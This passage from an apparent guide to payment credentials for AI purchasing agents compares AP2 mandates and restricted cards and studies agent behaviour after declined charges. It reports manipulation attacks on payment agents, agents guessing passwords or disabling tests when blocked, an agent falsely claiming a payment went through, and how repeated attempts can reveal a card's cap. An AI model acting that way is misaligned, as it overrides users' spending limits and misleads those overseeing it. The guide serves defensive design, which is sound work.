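5. A credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
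6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout.

If the manager approves two HX-40 cartridges and the agent then swaps them for HX-42s, Harbor would have to sign a new checkout with a different hash, and the approved mandates wouldn't match it. This closes the gap in the office's own basket check, but only at merchants and processors that support AP2.

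AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. The user approves "open" mandates that set limits, such as a range of amounts and a list of allowed payees. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular cart, and the merchant and payment companies check that the cart is within the limits. The user never sees the final cart, so the result depends on how well the agent turned the request into limits.

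Google added support for these unattended purchases in version 0.2, released in April 2026. When Aviv and colleagues tested that version, no complete public deployment existed, and Google's public code covered only part of the protocol.

### How the credentials compare with cards

| Credential | Seller | Total | Product | Expiry | Acceptance | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category-limited card | Any with an allowed code | Cap at authorization | Not checked | Varies by provider | Ordinary card checkouts | Only the card's settings |
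| Single-use card | Any, unless also locked | Cap at authorization | Not checked | After one counted payment | Ordinary card checkouts | Only the card's settings |
| Shared Payment Token | One seller | Maximum at capture | Not checked | Set by the agent | Participating sellers | None unless a wallet such as Link adds it |
| Link one-time card | Named in the request | Amount the customer approved | Shown to the customer, not checked | 12 hours in Stripe's sample | Ordinary card checkouts | Approval of the amount |
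| Visa Intelligent Commerce | One merchant | Specific amount | No check described | User can cancel the instruction | Guest checkout or the merchant's own connection | Instruction confirmed with a passkey |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Recorded mandate, according to a vendor |
| AP2, user present | Merchant that signed the checkout | Exact amount | Exact cart | Mandates expire | Participating merchants and processors | Signed mandates for the cart |
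| AP2, user away | Allowed payees, if specified | Range | Only as far as the limits specify | Mandates expire | Participating merchants and processors | Signed limits |

### How a $50 purchase acquired $80 of authority

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one kind of deployment. They built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

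In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while the user is away. Part of the agent's software is supposed to warn the user if the proposed limits are looser than the request. But an update has changed its instructions, so it now accepts looser limits when circumstances seem to justify them.

The merchant claims that buying a $50 camera may require authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The agent turns this into a limit of $80 with no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen doesn't hide these terms, but it presents the extra $30 as headroom and gives no warning, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

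The attack needs a dishonest merchant, a faulty update and a user who accepts the merchant's explanation, so it doesn't show that ordinary AP2 purchases are likely to go wrong. The researchers' main remedy is a fixed rule, outside the AI model, that rejects any maximum above the user's stated limit. They also want the screen to show the exact maximum and a warning if there is no payee restriction. A merchant could then explain a fee to the user but couldn't raise the limit by doing so.

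Other demonstrations exploited the systems around the mandates. In one, the agent accepted a look-alike service that supported only an older version of AP2 with weaker protection against reuse of a mandate. In another, a fraudster's agent supplied its own low-risk rating, and the companies checking the payment accepted the rating.

The count of eight high-risk threats could change with small differences in judgment. For the threat of misleading information before approval, the researchers averaged a general severity score of 8.3 with an agent-specific score of 6.5, then multiplied by 0.97 to get 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for "high". Lowering one of the ten factors in the agent-specific score by half a point would reduce the result to 6.9, which is medium. The ratings were still fairly reproducible, as eight other raters arrived at the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The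 study didn't measure how often such attacks occur or whether card networks and issuers would stop the resulting charges.

### What a fixed check stopped in APort Vault

A fixed check can be very effective when the rule is precise. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested one with 4,371 attacks from a competition between March and August 2026, in which contestants tried to make an AI payment agent at a simulated bank break its payment policy. Uchibeke then replayed their messages to 14 models from eight AI developers, producing about 226,000 completed tests.

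| Level | Payment policy | Tests in which the model alone requested a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One approved recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | One approved recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and audit codes | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

These rates don't measure how often the attacks succeeded. At Level 4 the model was supposed to make documented payments to the approved recipient, and at Level 5 it was instructed to try a payment that a guard would intercept.

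Uchibeke tested one arrangement in which the bank carried out whatever payment the model requested, and another in which ordinary software first checked each request against the policy. At Levels 2 to 4, the model paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 tests without the check and in none of 69,297 with it.

Payments still went through in 25,370 of those tests, so the check didn't achieve this by blocking everything. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers the models requested, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't approved. One group of attacks used fake messages suggesting that the recipient had already passed verification. Seven models fell for these when working alone, but the check was based on the actual recipient, so it refused the transfers.

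Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, although he released most of the data and the analysis code. The 140 forbidden payments also came from only 24 of 790 contestant sessions, and 67 came from a single session, so the zero is less certain than it would be with 69,297 independent tests. Treating each session as one observation, Uchibeke puts the upper bound at 0.38 percent.

Matching the recipient was also easier in the benchmark than it is for a card issuer, because the simulated bank knew the exact recipient, whereas a shop's name or ID can change from one card charge to the next. Uchibeke didn't test ordinary customer requests, so the results don't provide a false-decline rate. He also didn't judge whether the payments permitted in 25,370 tests should have been. All of those tests began with messages from people trying to get money out of the bank.

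### Whether richer credentials solve the problem

According to the companies that sell them, these credentials do more than record consent. Visa says it validates each step against the user's authenticated instruction, and Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* says that capturing the customer's intent allows verification that the agent is following it. This argument is strong when the instruction contains testable terms. If the manager personally enters Harbor and $149.99, Visa can refuse a different merchant or a higher amount, even if the agent has misunderstood the request.

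The argument is much weaker when the agent writes the terms. A credential can prove that the manager approved two HX-42 cartridges, but not that they fit the printer. AP2's trusted screen shows the actual cart, which gives the manager a chance to notice the wrong cartridge, but a manager who doesn't know which model the printer needs will probably approve it anyway.

A signed cart can also be used as evidence against the buyer. If the manager approved HX-40s and Harbor ships something else, the cart supports the office's complaint, but if the agent put HX-42s in the cart and the manager approved them, it would probably help Harbor defend the charge.

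Even a correct order may bring more than the user wanted. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computing service. The order, payment and delivery records are all valid, but the service arrives with administrator access and an outside network connection. Zhu and Wang propose withholding a purchased resource until software checks what the resource can do. They accept that a mandate could include a suitable restriction, but someone would still have to check the delivered service against it.

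### When an ordinary restricted card is better

For the toner order, the office should still use the single-use card with two office-supply codes and a $149.99 cap. It works at Harbor's existing checkout, and a person can set the cap without relying on the agent's interpretation. In the camera example, a card the user had personally capped at $50 would have declined the $80 charge.

A restricted card also suits routine purchases when nobody is available to approve each one. Link's approval step could delay a cheap order until the manager responds, and a manager who gets frequent requests may approve them without reading them.

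AP2 is worth using when the exact goods matter, the merchant supports it and a person will read the cart. A Shared Payment Token is useful when the office needs a firm limit on the final charge. It may also be the only one of these options that works with sellers that charge software directly instead of offering a checkout page. Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* says those sellers take tokens, not card numbers.

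The office can also combine the two approaches, because Stripe lets a company create a Shared Payment Token, or a Visa or Mastercard agent token, from one of its restricted cards. For example, a person can cap the card at $149.99 before the agent creates a token for $138. If the agent mistakenly requests a token for $180, the card's cap should still block the charge, but the office should test this with a small purchase first.

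## What purchasing agents do when a card is declined

Suppose the toner order at Harbor comes to $153 with shipping, and the issuer declines it because the card's cap is $149.99. The checkout page may show only "card declined". The agent might see the same message if it had mistyped the expiry date, a fraud filter had refused the charge, or the issuer didn't allow purchases by agents. Each cause calls for a different response, and an agent that guesses wrong may buy something the user didn't want.

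### What the agent can learn from a refusal

The company that runs the card usually knows more about why a charge was declined than the agent does. Stripe records `spending_controls` when a charge breaks a limit, `insufficient_funds` when the account is short of money, `verification_failed` for errors such as a wrong expiry date, and `suspected_fraud` when Stripe's own risk checks block the charge. Stripe sends these codes to the company, so an agent that sees only the shop's checkout page doesn't receive them. `spending_controls` can refer to either the amount or the category, so the company has to compare the charge with its own rules to find out which limit applied.

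Some purchases fail before any request reaches the issuer. Walmart's human-verification checks interrupted sessions of Muse, Meta's shopping assistant, even though Walmart works with Muse, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. Walmart said it hadn't meant to stop the assistant, whereas Amazon blocks it deliberately. In both cases, the user sees an unfinished purchase. If the card's log has no entry for the attempt, the shop may have blocked the agent, in which case raising the card's limit would not help. However, Stripe's log also omits some real declines.

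### Issuers that refuse agents

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American credit-card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that customers have given their card numbers, according to a Wall Street Journal report of November 13, 2026, carried by Mint. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't explain how the bank recognizes an agent. Agents do shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup when customers allow it. Executives at other large banks told the Journal that detecting and blocking agents would be difficult or impossible, so some banks may be allowing these purchases because they can't stop them.

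Banks have separate policies on agents that log in to accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to a customer's account or transact within its banking platforms. Agents can still shop with Citigroup cards. Wells Fargo allows logins at the customer's own risk. A user who reads that a bank has blocked agents should check whether the block covers card purchases.

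A Chase customer can still use an agent through Link's one-time cards. The customer should decide whether to do this, because the bank has refused direct use and its terms may cover use through Link. A customer who mistakes the refusal for a low spending limit might raise the limit, which would leave the card less protected without fixing the problem.

### Five responses to a decline

An agent can respond to the declined toner order in ways that range from stopping to hunting for a charge the issuer will approve.

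| Response | When it respects the user's intent | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Whenever the report is accurate | The agent gives a false or incomplete account |
| Retry unchanged | A temporary fault caused the decline and no order exists | The first order went through, or a limit caused the decline |
| Correct an error | The agent replaces a wrong detail with the true one | The agent guesses details until one works |
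| Change seller or basket | Another office-supply shop has the same two cartridges for $134 | The agent buys one cartridge, or a cheaper pair for another printer |
| Search for an amount that passes | Almost never, because the user asked for toner | The agent lets the card's cap decide what to buy |

Changing the seller or the items in the order is the hardest response to judge. The $134 order meets the manager's request, but the issuer would also approve an order for the wrong cartridges. An agent trying to complete the purchase could also try to get around the limit by restructuring the purchase or using another means of payment.

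### Evidence from refused transfers and blocked tools

No published experiment appears to measure how agents respond to declined cards. The nearest evidence is indirect, mostly from refused transfers, capped refunds and blocked coding tools.

In one *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) test, a simulated user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to transfer $1,000 from an account that held $180. The agent checked the transfer first, received a refusal for insufficient funds and told the user. The user lowered the amount to $50, and the agent sent it. This was a good response because the user chose the new amount. But it is a single successful run, presented as an illustration, and the agent received a clear reason for the refusal.

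*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to a spending cap. Six models received a request for a refund above a $500 limit and were supposed to pass the request to someone else. In one setup, software outside the model rejected refunds above the limit, and no forbidden refund went through. The researchers work for Skilder, which develops that software, and tested a simulated version. A check like this would still allow a $500 refund to a customer who was owed $700 and hadn't agreed to take less.

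Coding experiments give a better idea of how long agents persist. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, asked eight models to repair software and made some of the repairs impossible without outside help, for example by making the files read-only. The agents found enough evidence of the problem in 98.6 percent of these runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34 percent of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

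Some agents also tried things they shouldn't have, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests. This happened in 18 percent of the blocked runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, always after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

The researchers then added a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
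|---|---|---|
| Average calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Reached the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Attempted something unsafe after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The tool had a small drawback, as agents gave up in ten runs where a retry would have cleared the fault. It also made little difference to models that rarely used it, such as Qwen3-Coder 30B, which asked for help in only 19.7 percent of the runs that needed it. The study didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and an agent may treat a refused payment differently from a locked file. The results are still a good reason to give a purchasing agent an easy way to report a decline.

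Persistence also depends on the kind of refusal. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents met an average of 10.5 refusals per trial when they hit a network block and 1.4 when they lacked a system privilege. Some of the network refusals may have come from software that retries automatically. Agents may also have kept trying because a blocked connection looks like a temporary fault, and a "card declined" message with no reason given could look like one too.

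Agents can also give up too soon. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested open models on temporary errors, where the correct response was to repeat the same call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of them never did. The researchers then built software that restated errors and added instructions for the next step. On one benchmark, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points with small models and 10.5 points with larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on another.

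Recovery improved further when the software around the model received the exact kind of fault. The models tested are smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so the recovery rates may not carry over, but the result supports giving agents clear reasons for a decline.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and didn't check the next page. The agent claimed to see a message confirming the payment, but the page still showed the payment form. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents make false claims like this.

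An agent can also pay twice. Duplicate payments were the main failure in 55 of the 960 payment runs in the Agent Money Benchmark by Chen, Hsieh and Fu. In many of those 55 runs, the seller asked for a second payment, so the count doesn't measure how often an agent would duplicate an order after a decline.

### How repeated attempts reveal a limit

An agent can work out a card's per-charge cap from approvals and refusals alone. Suppose it knows that the cap is between $0 and $256 and tries $128. An approval means the cap is in the upper half of the range, and a refusal means it is in the lower half. Trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time halves it again, so eight attempts in total narrow the range to $1.

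With the toner card's $149.99 cap, the search would go like this:

| Attempt | Amount | Answer | Range that contains the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $128 | Approved | $128 to $256 |
| 2 | $192 | Declined | $128 to $192 |
| 3 | $160 | Declined | $128 to $160 |
| 4 | $144 | Approved | $144 to $160 |
| 5 | $152 | Declined | $144 to $152 |
| 6 | $148 | Approved | $148 to $152 |
| 7 | $150 | Declined | $148 to $150 |
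| 8 | $149 | Approved | $149 to $150 |

A wider range adds little protection, since doubling it to $512 requires only one more attempt. The approved attempts are a better obstacle because each one is a real charge, and the four in this example total $569. A single-use card would close after the first approval, and a $149.99 cap on total spending would refuse every attempt after the first, for $128.

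The agent loses nothing when a charge is declined, and on Stripe a decline doesn't use up a single-use card, so a separate limit on declined attempts is useful. If the company froze the card after two declines, this search would end at the third attempt, with the range still $32 wide. Allowing a third decline would narrow the range to $8. An agent can also learn roughly where the cap is without trying to, by removing items from a basket until the charge goes through.

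Visa and Mastercard also restrict how often a merchant may resubmit a declined charge. They charge acquirers fees for excessive attempts, and an acquirer can pass these on to the merchant. The limits and fees vary by region and reason for decline, and the networks revise them, so a merchant should ask its acquirer for the current schedule. The rules give a merchant a reason to stop an agent that keeps pressing the Pay button. They protect the cardholder much less, because the agent can try the same card at another merchant.

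### How much to tell the agent

A clear reason for the decline can help an honest agent fix the right problem, but it can also help a misguided agent or a thief find a charge that will go through. The company can reduce this risk by sending the reason privately through its own software, so the shop doesn't see it. The agent could still reveal the reason if text on a deceptive web page led it to do so.

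Revealing a limit does little harm when the agent already has the figure. The manager said "under $150", so telling the agent that $153 is too much reveals almost nothing new and lets it look for cheaper shipping immediately. But telling an agent about the $5,000 monthly cap on a $50 software subscription would show it how much more it could spend. Fraud checks need the most secrecy, since a thief who has the card number could use the details of a decline to adjust the next attempt.

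A reasonable compromise is to send a short reason without the card's limit or remaining balance. For a card issued through Stripe, the company could use these codes:

| What the company's records show | Code for the agent | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The charge is above the limit | `over_limit` | Find a cheaper order that meets the whole request, or ask |
| The seller or its category isn't allowed | `seller_not_allowed` | Try another seller that the request allows, or ask |
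| `verification_failed` | `check_details` | Correct the details once from the card record |
| `webhook_timeout` or `webhook_error`, with a decline | `temporary` | Confirm that no order exists, then retry once |
| `suspected_fraud`, or a canceled or inactive card | `stop` | Ask the user |
| No record of the attempt | `unknown` | Ask the user |

A single duplicate order can cancel the savings from automatic retries. Suppose 20 of 100 declines are temporary, one retry clears each of them, and asking the manager would have cost $5 each time. The retries save $100, which is the cost given earlier for one unwanted duplicate. The agent should therefore check for an existing order before it retries.

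### A procedure for declined charges

The software that gives the agent its card details should enforce the count and the freeze. An office without such software can follow the same steps by hand.

1. **Record the attempt.** Save the time, shop, basket, total and exact error message. If Stripe has no record of a decline, its support staff will want the time, the card, the cardholder and the merchant.

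2. **Look for an existing order.** Check the shop account, the email inbox and the card's approved charges. If the evidence conflicts, ask the user before trying again.

3. **Send the agent a reason code.** The software should read the reason from the card provider's records, because the agent's own interpretation of the checkout page may be wrong.

4. **Allow one more attempt.** The agent can use it for the correction or retry that the code permits. If the code says to ask, the agent doesn't get another attempt without the user's approval.

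5. **Freeze the card after a second decline.** Count declines for the whole order, or the agent could restart the count with a new card. Include failed checkouts that never reached the card provider's log. On Mercury's agent cards, a freeze takes effect immediately and only a person can lift it. A freeze won't stop the shop from collecting a charge that the issuer has already approved.

6. **Ask the user what to do.** The message should include what the agent tried, whether any order exists and what the choices are.

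*AC4A* (2026) proposes an access-control system for agents that supports a similar last step. In its "Ask" mode, the agent requests permission and, where possible, tells the user exactly which access the system denied. In another mode, the agent keeps retrying until it has the permission, which would be a poor choice for a card.

The question to the user needs a fixed form because agents often leave out important details. In the study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, requests for help almost always described the obstacle, but 35.7 percent didn't fully explain what the agent had already done. For a purchase, the missing detail could be an order that has already gone through. A useful message about the toner might read:

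> The issuer declined two orders for HX-40 cartridges: $153 at Harbor and $151 at Quayside. Both totals are above your $150 limit. Neither shop has an order on file. Harbor can deliver next week for $145. Would you like me to order from Harbor at that price, or would you rather raise your limit for delivery this week or not order at all?

Whether to get the toner next week for $145 or this week for $153 depends on how urgently the office needs it, and the card's settings can't express that urgency. If the manager accepts the higher price, creating a new single-use card for $153 is safer than raising the old card's limit.
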